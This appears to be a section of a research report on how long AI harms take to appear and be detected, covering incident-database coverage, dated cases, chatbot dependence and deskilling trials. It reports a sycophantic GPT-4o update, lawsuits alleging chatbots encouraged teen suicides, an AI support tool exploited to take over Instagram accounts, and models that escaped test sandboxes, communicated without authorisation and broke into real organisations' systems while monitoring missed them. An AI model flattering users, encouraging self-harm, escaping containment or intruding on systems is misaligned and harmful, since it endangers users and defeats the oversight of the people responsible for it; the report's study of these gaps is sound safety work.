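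The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database because the two records do not cover the same events. The vehicle incidents include cases from outside California and cases that were not collisions, such as a navigation app's directions during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. California's reports probably include many minor bumps that no editor would consider AI incidents. Comparing only serious collisions in California would be a better test and might show much closer agreement.

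Even so, the figures give a rough idea of the detection probability. The Californian data contain 793 collision reports, while the database has 75 vehicle incidents of all kinds from everywhere. The database can therefore include at most about one in ten of the Californian collisions.

Low detection affects the estimate much more than the disagreement over the lag. Suppose some collisions happened six months ago and none has appeared in the database. With perfect detection, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of collisions is 3.2 if 95% of reports appear within six months, and 3.7 if only 82% do. If the database records only one collision in ten, the limits rise to 32 and 37. Choosing the wrong lag distribution therefore changes the limit by about 16%, while ignoring missed collisions makes it a tenth of what it should be.

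No comparable official record exists for deepfakes, so nobody can check how many incidents the database misses.

### Which harms never enter the databases

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters that a case must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and record it. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of cases passed each filter, only 12% would enter the database. According to the paper, sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English-speaking victims are likely to pass most easily, and slow or diffuse harms to people in remote or marginalised groups least easily.

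The AI Incident Database also depends on a fairly small group of people. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received when the paper was written, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of them submit articles they happen to read, so they will probably miss a harm reported only in a local newspaper in a language none of them reads.

The same paper uses figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to estimate that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users. It found 12 matching entries for that year in the AI Incident Database, only six of which concerned individual people. The estimate is rough and may be much too high, since it applies results from deliberately difficult test conversations to all chatbots. A bad answer also doesn't always lead to an injury. But even if the true number were a hundred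 times smaller, the database would contain only a tiny fraction of the cases.

Accumulative harm, which builds up through repeated use or wide adoption, usually doesn't qualify as an incident because it has no single moment of onset. Atherton and McGregor require a specific event or a traceable series of events. If a source shows only a statistical pattern, such as a disparity in prices or rankings, editors should file it as an "issue" until someone can identify the underlying events. The AIAAIC Repository's definition is stricter because it requires an incident to be a "sudden" event.

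Editors need these rules to tell where one incident ends and the next begins, but the rules also mean that a longer search of the catalogue won't reveal an accumulative harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from the two databases and found that most harmed people or groups who had not used the AI system. They warn that this balance could change if the databases captured cumulative harms such as psychological addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking, which may fall largely on users.

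In principle, a lawsuit or a death can bring a gradual harm into the database. The incident date would then usually be the date of that event, or of the first harm anyone could document. The reporting lag would not include the preceding months of growing dependence, so a harm that took two years to develop could have a recorded lag of one day.

Reporting bias also affects harms that have a clear date. Li and colleagues expect the databases to miss much unauthorised use of AI at work and in universities, because the people involved hide it. Lags for these hidden cases could be far longer than those in either study, but incident databases can't measure them.

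### The missing measurement from release to harm

Allmendinger et al., Abraham et al. and Li et al. did not measure the time from a model's release until it causes harm, so the median of 117 days is not a suitable monitoring period after release. In the invented case of Nadia's tax return, a study of reporting lags would count only the last 232 of the 495 days between release and public report.

To measure the whole delay, researchers would have to know which model was involved and when its developer released it, and often they know neither. Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 1,706 had no organisation named as provider or deployer of the AI system. Atherton and McGregor rightly tell editors not to guess the developer from the style of an output or the popularity of a product. They ask editors to name the system in new records if the evidence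 supports it, but do not require them to add it to old ones.

Even with a complete set of release dates, researchers could not tell whether a harm came late because people were slow to adopt the model or because the harm took time to develop after they began using it. They would also need the date when the victim, or the offender in a case of fraud, first used the model. A developer may have that date in its account records, but a newspaper seldom will. Researchers would also have to correct the delays for truncation.

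## Dated cases from release to discovery

For a few incidents, company statements, court filings and official notices supply most of the dates that incident databases lack.

### An update withdrawn within days

OpenAI released GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in May 2024. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and that the problem was clear by Sunday. They began restoring the previous version on Monday, and OpenAI published a full account on 2 May.

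OpenAI probably detected the behaviour this quickly because it appeared in ordinary conversations and many people encountered it at once. But the company had detected a fault in the model rather than harm to a user. Its account mentions risks to mental health and the risk of emotional over-reliance, but identifies no one who was harmed. If someone quit a job that weekend with the model's encouragement, the consequences could have surfaced months after OpenAI withdrew the update.

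Before release, some expert testers had also warned that the model "felt" slightly off, although automated test results were generally good and a small trial with users went well. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

### Two deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025). His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege, through their lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months. DW reports that, according to the complaint, he first used ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with homework. Families' suits against OpenAI were still before a San Francisco court in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing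 OpenAI Over Deaths*.

According to the parents, about seven months passed between first use and the death. The filing came 137 days after the death. Seven months is an upper limit on the latency, because the alleged harm would have begun before the death, on a date nobody can identify.

An earlier case took longer to reach a court. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, aged 14, and that his mother sued Character.AI that October. She alleges that one of the company's chatbots, which play fictional characters, encouraged him to take his own life. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). If the settlement stands, no court will decide whether the chatbot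 contributed to his death.

OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update 13 days after Adam Raine died, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. The company's monitors noticed a change of tone within three days. The harm his parents attribute to earlier versions of the same model became public more than four months after he died.

New claims can also keep arriving long after the first. In one week of October 2026, more than two years after GPT-4o's release, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits allege a range of wrongs, including the collection of children's data.

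### The takeover of Instagram accounts

Meta began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook on 4 December 2025 and extended it to Instagram on 19 March 2026, according to its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025, later updated). Outsiders then used an AI-assisted recovery tool to reset the passwords of accounts they did not own. The entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people affected. 404 Media first reported the story on 1 June, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'*.

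Counting from 19 March, the attacks began on day 29, Meta discovered them on day 73, and the public learned of them on day 74. Counting from the Facebook test instead would add 105 days to each figure, but the assistant was not yet on Instagram then.

Many owners must have noticed quickly that they had lost their accounts, but they had little reason to suspect Meta's AI assistant, because hackers were taking over Instagram accounts long before it existed. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the tool "functioned as intended", and blamed a missing check in separate code. Anyone monitoring only the model's answers could therefore have missed the problem.

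Meta disabled the tool on the day of discovery and said on 1 June that it had fixed the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Those reports may have concerned earlier takeovers or different attacks, but they are a reason to keep monitoring after a fix.

### Break-ins during safety tests

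In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The activity lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

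In late May, an OpenAI team saw the models communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated the matter. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, cites this admission by OpenAI in a letter to its competitor Anthropic. The date of detection is late May if detection means seeing the first sign, mid-July if it means noticing the break-in, and 21 July at the latest if it means identifying the source.

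The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Its staff began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

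The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, so spot checks would probably have missed them. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. A 95% chance would have required sampling about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total (solving 1 − (1 − f)⁶ = 0.95, where f is the share of runs sampled).

The evidence had existed since April and the search took two days, so most of the three-month delay passed before anyone looked. Casar objects that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. OpenAI had a similar gap. It acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

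Meta also had an incident, which it learned of from Irregular, an outside testing firm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Google's incidents dated from May and also occurred in Irregular's tests. Willison writes that Google knew about them in July but disclosed them only after a newspaper asked. The reporting lag for outsiders therefore depended on Google's view that the incidents did not warrant disclosure.

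These delays are a poor basis for estimating the distribution of discovery times, because the discoveries were not independent. If the Hugging Face break-in had happened in October, Anthropic might have taken six months to find its April incident.

### The timelines side by side

The two test incidents have no release date, because the harm did not come from public use.

| Case | Release | First exposure | Harm begins | Detection | Public report |
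|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 24 April 2025 | No dated injury | 27 April 2025 | By 2 May 2025 |
| Adam Raine (allegations) | May 2024 | September 2024 | By 11 April 2025 | By 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Instagram takeovers | 19 March 2026 | By 17 April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| OpenAI test | None | During the test | 9 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
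| Anthropic's earliest incident | None | During the test | April 2026 | 23–24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |

Monitoring for 30 days would have been long enough to catch the problem with the sycophantic update. In the Instagram case, it would have ended the day after the attacks began, before there was any sign of them, but 90 days would have been enough. A year of monitoring after GPT-4o's release would have ended in May 2025, a month after Adam Raine died and three months before his parents sued.

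### Abilities and flaws that people discover late

People sometimes discover what a model can do long after its release, but a monitoring period that counts from release assumes that the harm becomes possible at release. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that AI models already available to the public could power a computer worm (a malicious program that spreads between devices) that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this more worrying than the break-ins during tests. People can run the models on their own machines, where the developers cannot observe incidents.

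The absence of such worms before June was weak evidence about what would follow, because few people may have known that the attack was possible. If an ability becomes known D months after release, the share of cases that should have appeared by month t is F(t − D) instead of F(t). Suppose latency is exponential with a mean of 6 months, everyone starts using the model at release, and the ability becomes known in month 10. By the end of a 12-month monitoring period, only 28% of the cases should have appeared, instead of 86%.

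A discovery about what a model can do restarts the monitoring period only for harms that depend on that discovery. A year without reports of bad medical advice is still informative after someone shows that the model can help with a cyberattack. An update can weaken earlier evidence about every behaviour it affects. GPT-4o had been in use for 11 months when the sycophantic version appeared. OpenAI had made five major updates in about a year, so the average version lasted roughly two months. A six-month monitoring period that restarted with each update would rarely have finished.

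By the time of a late discovery, many other products may already depend on the model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. This makes withdrawal harder, but it also means that many people are exposed from the first day of the new count. Common harms from ordinary use should therefore show up sooner than they would have after release. Misuse may still build up slowly, since offenders have to hear about the method. The method used on Instagram spread through channels on the messaging app Telegram, according to The Next Web.

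Monitoring that starts when a flaw becomes public can also start too late. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers had used 42% of exploited software vulnerabilities before anyone disclosed them. Monitors who learn of a flaw therefore need to search old records as well as watch for new cases.

### Why early silence says little about serious misuse

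The Instagram attackers needed little more than access to the support tool, and they began within a month. A more ambitious crime may require an offender to complete several steps in order, and it cannot happen until the slowest is done. This makes very short delays rare, even if the average delay stays the same.

Suppose that preparation has four stages, each with an independent, exponentially distributed length and a mean of 3 months. The share of eventual cases that have occurred by month t is

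F(t) = 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t/3

The table compares this with a single exponential delay that has the same 12-month mean. The last two columns give the probability that the harm exists if nothing has happened yet, starting from a 20% prior and assuming one eventual case and perfect detection.

| Months without a case | Cases so far, one stage | Cases so far, four stages | Probability of harm, one stage | Probability of harm, four stages |
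|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% | 16.3% | 19.7% |
| 6 | 39% | 14% | 13.2% | 17.6% |
| 12 | 63% | 57% | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| 24 | 86% | 96% | 3.3% | 1.0% |

With four stages, three months without a detected crime barely changes the probability. Two years without one is more reassuring than it would be with a single stage, because almost every plan should have been carried out by then. The two-year result depends on the invented numbers. Real offenders may pause for years, and secrecy makes detection less likely. In the early months, monitors can learn more from signs of preparation, such as accounts the developer has blocked for suspicious requests, than from the absence of a completed crime.

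### What a single case can prove

One well-documented case can show that a long delay is possible, but not how often delays of that length occur. Anthropic's April incident, for example, shows that a developer can fail to notice such a break-in within a month. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler makes a similar point about the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, which in its view show that the risk is real but do not establish an industry pattern. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google also involved the same testing firm, so they are weaker evidence of a general problem than three unconnected cases would be.

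Anthropic at least knows how many runs it reviewed. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate applies to tests that were accidentally connected to the internet and lacked the safeguards Anthropic adds for public use.

Even a complete count of deaths like those in the lawsuits would not show how ChatGPT affects the number of suicides. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week, according to JURIST. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. Working out how many deaths it causes or prevents would require comparing its users with similar people who do not use it.

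Known cases are also an uneven selection. The Instagram dates are unusually precise because Meta had to notify state authorities. A lawsuit needs an identifiable victim and someone willing to sue. Williams and Scurrell argue that harms to people's development, such as dependence on a chatbot or loss of skills, surface slowly and are hard to attribute.

A collection of cases can overrepresent harms that appear quickly and are easy to detect. Suppose two harms will eventually affect equally many people, all exposed on the same day. One has an exponentially distributed delay with a mean of 1 month and a 50% chance of being detected, and the other has a mean of 36 months and a 10% chance. After a year, the record would contain about 18 cases of the fast harm for every case of the slow one. The timelines above have the same limitation. The earliest release among them was in May 2024, so by December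 2026 none could have shown a delay of more than 31 months.

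## Experiments and long-term studies of dependence and lost skills

Accumulative harm, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, has no single moment of onset for an incident database or a court to record, unlike a case of COVID-19, in which symptoms begin on a particular day. To date the start of dependence, researchers have to choose a level of it and use the day a person reaches that level.

The amount of harm depends on how much someone uses the model, how the model behaves and what else is going on in the person's life. The harm may also reverse. Someone who gives up a chatbot companion may start seeing friends again within weeks, so a survey a year later would find nothing wrong.

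Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, distinguish harm from a single reply, such as a bad answer to someone in crisis, from harm that comes only with prolonged exposure. In the second case, a reviewer often can't identify any single reply as wrong. The person affected may also not notice the slowest changes, such as a shift in what they expect from other people.

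### Trajectory neglect

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety work systematically underestimates harms that accumulate, because it concentrates on catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this "trajectory neglect". In their main example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation, and a reviewer would approve it. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the user accepts. Developers who sample replies and find none unacceptable therefore can't conclude that the system is safe for sustained use.

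Li, Jiang and Liu base their argument on research into social media, which they use as a guide to what researchers should measure. In one study, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. In another, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being in some adolescents and worse in others. Li, Jiang and Liu say explicitly that these findings don't prove chatbots have the same effects.

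They also warn that a change in a user is not in itself harm. People ask for advice because they want to change something, and a good assistant may leave them more confident or less lonely. Anyone who claims harm has to name a bad outcome and examine whether using the AI leads to it.

Li, Jiang and Liu cite research in which AI companions reduced momentary loneliness after use over one week. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews similar results, but also describes a study of longer use in which lonely people turned to companions and then drifted further from their offline relationships. The same person might feel better after every conversation and still be more isolated after a year, and a week-long study could detect only the first effect.

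### Trials of chatbots and companions

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest early trials. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different modes of interaction and types of conversation with a chatbot for four weeks. The participants sent over 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

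The second result is hard to interpret because the amount of use was not randomly assigned. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use chatbots more. The first result is also weaker than it seems because the trial compared kinds of chatbot use with one another. If every kind were equally harmful, the groups would still look alike.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the chatbot warm, chatty and eager for a relationship, and subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five vector strengths. Participants talked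 to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their feelings and personal lives or about government policy.

People liked the relationship-seeking versions at first but got used to them. After the first conversation, participants rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but after the twentieth, only 4 points more. Attachment, however, grew. Each week the researchers asked participants how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This sadness was on average 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with the warmer versions. Participants also felt less understood over time.

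Wanting something more while liking it less is a pattern known from addiction. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of participants and estimate that the relationship-seeking versions produced one additional case for every 23 people exposed. Their estimate rises to one for every 11 among people who also talked about emotional topics.

The 23% is the share of participants whose sadness rose and whose liking fell over four weeks. It is not a rate of addiction, because some people's ratings would change this way by chance. Sadness rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% would show both, which is more than the 23% observed. The difference between the versions is better evidence because it comes from random assignment.

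The trial found no effect of the chatbot's warmth on well-being. The difference in emotional health between the relationship-seeking and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval, −0.05 to 0.05). People who talked about their feelings ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. But they did no worse than 1,506 people in a second trial who had talked to the chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect they missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm. The comparison between trials is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to them.

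Four weeks was not long enough to see where attachment would level off. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect growing attachment, the approaching end or both. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by letting a random half of the participants continue for another month. The trial also ended with the last conversations, so it can't show how quickly the sadness faded.

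Dropout is a smaller problem. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91%) stayed to the end, and the share did not differ between versions. Participants probably stayed partly because the researchers paid them £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completed weeks. In ordinary life, people stop using a chatbot they dislike and may talk for hours to one they love. The trial gives a reliable estimate of how a small fixed dose affects an average adult, but little evidence about heavy users.

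Guingrich and Graziano ran a smaller trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), that assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for 10 minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so this one could easily have missed a moderate effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. Without the word-game group, researchers might have mistaken an ordinary habit for dependence on AI.

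Other recent results are less reassuring. Li, Jiang and Liu describe a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which three weeks with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfying they found real-world social contact. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. If participants chose how much to use a companion, this result is ambiguous in the same way as the heavy-use result in Fang and colleagues' trial, because people who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to a companion.

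### Lost skills

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decline of an existing skill through lack of practice. In principle, the remedy is simply to start practising again.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The date of each examination determined whether the system was on. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with 648 unassisted ones from the three months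 after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the difference, −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points).

Critics doubt that the doctors lost any skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises their objections: the patients in the two periods differed, the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. But they acknowledge that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

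Another figure from the study also supports the critics. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before the AI was introduced. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors worked faster. Budzyń and colleagues instead favor the explanation that doctors had become worse without AI, and that earlier trials therefore overstated its benefits. The data fit all three explanations. The decline was also uneven, at 15.1 percentage points among the five female doctors and 2.9 among the fourteen male doctors, so a few doctors may account for much of it.

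The study can't show whether the decline was still growing, because it gives only one average for the three months before and one for the three months after. The loss could have appeared in the first week or worsened steadily until March 2022. The study also left out doctors who did not work in both periods.

A longer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

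| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

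Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI regularly. The last phase of the Norwegian study lasted months for many doctors, so its average could also hide a loss that disappeared within a few weeks. If this explanation is right, researchers who test doctors only after AI is removed will miss the harm, even though it would still affect patients whose doctor works without AI one day a week.

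Uneven participation raised the less experienced doctors' average detection rate in the last phase. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies, while the other four, who had higher detection rates, performed 82 to 132. If each doctor had performed the same share of the examinations as in the first phase, the group's final rate would have been about 30%, slightly below the original 31.9% instead of above it. This adjusted figure is rough because three of the doctors performed so few examinations.

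Okumura and colleagues ran another colonoscopy study over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

Other experiments have found effects within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. People don't forget arithmetic that quickly, so the cause was probably reduced effort or missed practice. A single session can't show whether such effects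 add up over a year of daily use or disappear by the next morning.

In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help did worse after the researchers removed it. Their performance depended more on how much they kept reasoning independently than on how often they asked. A developer that counts only requests could therefore misjudge which users are losing skills. But participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more.

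*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people's problem-solving in three waves. Use of AI for regular work rose from 19.0% in the first wave to 65.2% in the third. The paper describes erosion of skill, but its evidence is people's confidence in solving problems and checking answers. Researchers would need to test people without AI to determine whether confidence fell because they had become worse at a task or because the AI had exposed mistakes they used to overlook.

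People who are still learning a skill face a different risk, because they may never acquire it. Williams and Scurrell suspect that handing over a task does more damage at this stage than later, but they treat this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested properly. A failure to learn would be harder to detect than deskilling, since there is no earlier performance to compare with.

### How the threshold sets the onset

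Suppose two users, Maya and Ben, regularly answer a questionnaire that scores their dependence on a chatbot from 0 to 100. Both start at 20. Maya's score rises by 4 points a month, while Ben's rises quickly and then levels off just below 60, following the curve 20 + 40(1 − e^(−t/3)), where t is the number of months since first use. The table shows when each would count as dependent under four possible thresholds.

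| Threshold | Maya's onset | Ben's onset |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 months | 0.9 months |
| 40 | 5 months | 2.1 months |
| 50 | 7.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 60 | 10 months | never |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 delays onset by more than two months for both users, although neither of them has changed. The threshold also determines who is harmed at all. Ben becomes dependent first at a threshold of 50 but never does at 60, so a cure model would count him as not susceptible.

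Measurement error makes the dates even less certain. If the questionnaire can be wrong by 5 points in either direction, Ben's onset at a threshold of 50 could be anywhere between 2.9 and 6.2 months. The uncertainty is greatest where the curve is flattest, because a small error in the score there corresponds to a long stretch of time.

A survey can also miss harm that has already reversed. If Ben stops using the chatbot in month 6 and his score returns to 20 by month 9, a survey in month 12 will miss the roughly two months he spent above 50.

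Researchers can make a threshold less arbitrary by tying it to consequences, such as lost sleep, missed work or seeing friends less often, and by setting it before they see the data. They should also publish results for several thresholds to show whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

### What replaces a percentile window

Setting a monitoring window at a percentile of the delays before harm begins requires an onset date for each case. Harms that accumulate gradually have no clear onset date, so they fail the first of the four conditions for a window based on biology. Researchers can instead estimate how large the effect is after a given period at a given level of use, and whether it is still growing.

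A short trial without a visible effect sets only a loose limit on what happens later. Suppose that a trial of length T rules out an average effect larger than u, and that any effect grows at a constant rate. After a longer time H, the effect could then be as large as

u × H/T

Kirk and colleagues' result for emotional health rules out an average difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations after 4 weeks. If the effect grows steadily, the limit after 52 weeks is 0.05 × 52/4 = 0.65 standard deviations, which would be a large effect. Under the same assumption, a trial with the same precision would have to last 13 weeks to rule out more than 0.2 standard deviations at one year. The real effect could be smaller than this calculation implies if people get used to a chatbot, or larger if their friendships decay slowly at first and then quickly.

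An average can also hide a badly affected minority. If emotional health fell by one standard deviation in 5% of users and stayed the same in everyone else, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers therefore need to look at individual trajectories and at groups they expect to be vulnerable, and to choose those groups in advance so that they don't mistake chance differences for harm.

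Following the same people matters because a product's users change over time. Suppose half of a chatbot's users score 60 for dependence, half score 20, and nobody's score ever changes. The average is 40. If half of the low scorers lose interest and leave, the average among the remaining users rises to about 47. A developer that surveyed only active users each month would wrongly conclude that people were becoming more dependent. If the people who leave are instead the ones the chatbot has harmed, the same surveys would make it look safer than it is. Researchers can check for both errors only if they keep contacting people who have stopped using the product.

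To separate cause from coincidence, researchers need to vary the dose at random. Kirk and colleagues did this for the chatbot's warmth and found that attachment peaked at a moderate setting, 0.5 on their scale from −1 to 1, and was lower at the maximum. If they had tested only the extreme versions, they would have missed the most habit-forming one. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a setting of about 0.28, not far from the peak. None of these trials randomly varied hours of use, the dose that worries people most. A developer could do so by offering randomly chosen users a daily limit or payment for taking a break.

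Comparison groups need a plausible alternative to talking to a chatbot, as the word games showed, because the effect of chatbot use depends on what it replaces. People lose more when it replaces time with friends than when it replaces watching television.

Researchers can learn whether harm lasts by following people after they stop using AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* notes that losing access to an established companion can cause distress or feelings of rejection. A survey in the first week could not separate that reaction from lasting harm, so researchers need to measure at least once more some months later. For skills, they should test people without AI during the period of use, just after it ends and again later. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each participant works both with and without AI, in random order.

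Some of these measurements are fairly easy to collect. Williams and Scurrell suggest tracking how well people perform tasks unaided and the ratio of their contact with AI to their contact with people. Other measurements depend on information that developers seldom have. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation later changed a user's behaviour or solved the problem. Finding out requires follow-up, but following people's private lives for a year has drawbacks. Li, Jiang and Liu warn that the search for harmful patterns could become a pretext for surveillance. They would match the evidence required to the product, with much longer studies for a permanent personal adviser than for a tool used for an isolated task.

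Long studies also risk producing results about a model that nobody uses any more. Kirk and colleagues' dose scale could partly solve this, because they also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. A developer could score a new model the same way and look up the effect people experienced at that dose. This would work only if the effect depends mainly on how warmly the model behaves, not on features such as a better memory or a more convincing voice.

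## What labour-market data show about slow economic effects

Suppose an accounting firm that used to hire ten trainees a year now hires eight, because software built on AI models does much of the routine checking. The two people who would have been hired never find out, and the firm couldn't name them either, so nobody can submit their case to an incident database.

The firm's bookkeeping program uses one developer's model, its tax program uses another's, and its staff ask a third developer's model questions directly. If the firm could replace any of these models with a rival's within days, withdrawing just one would not bring back either job, though withdrawing all three might. Each developer could then correctly say that its own model had not eliminated any jobs.

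Lost hires, like other accumulative harms, build up with no single moment of onset. They meet none of the four conditions for a monitoring window based on biology. The lack of an unexposed group is a particular problem, because even people who never use AI compete for work with people who do. Firms also adopted AI in different years, so a job-seeker's exposure has no start date from which to measure the delay before harm. Economists therefore usually study AI as a whole and compare occupations, firms or regions that it affects more with those it affects less.

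### Young workers in exposed occupations

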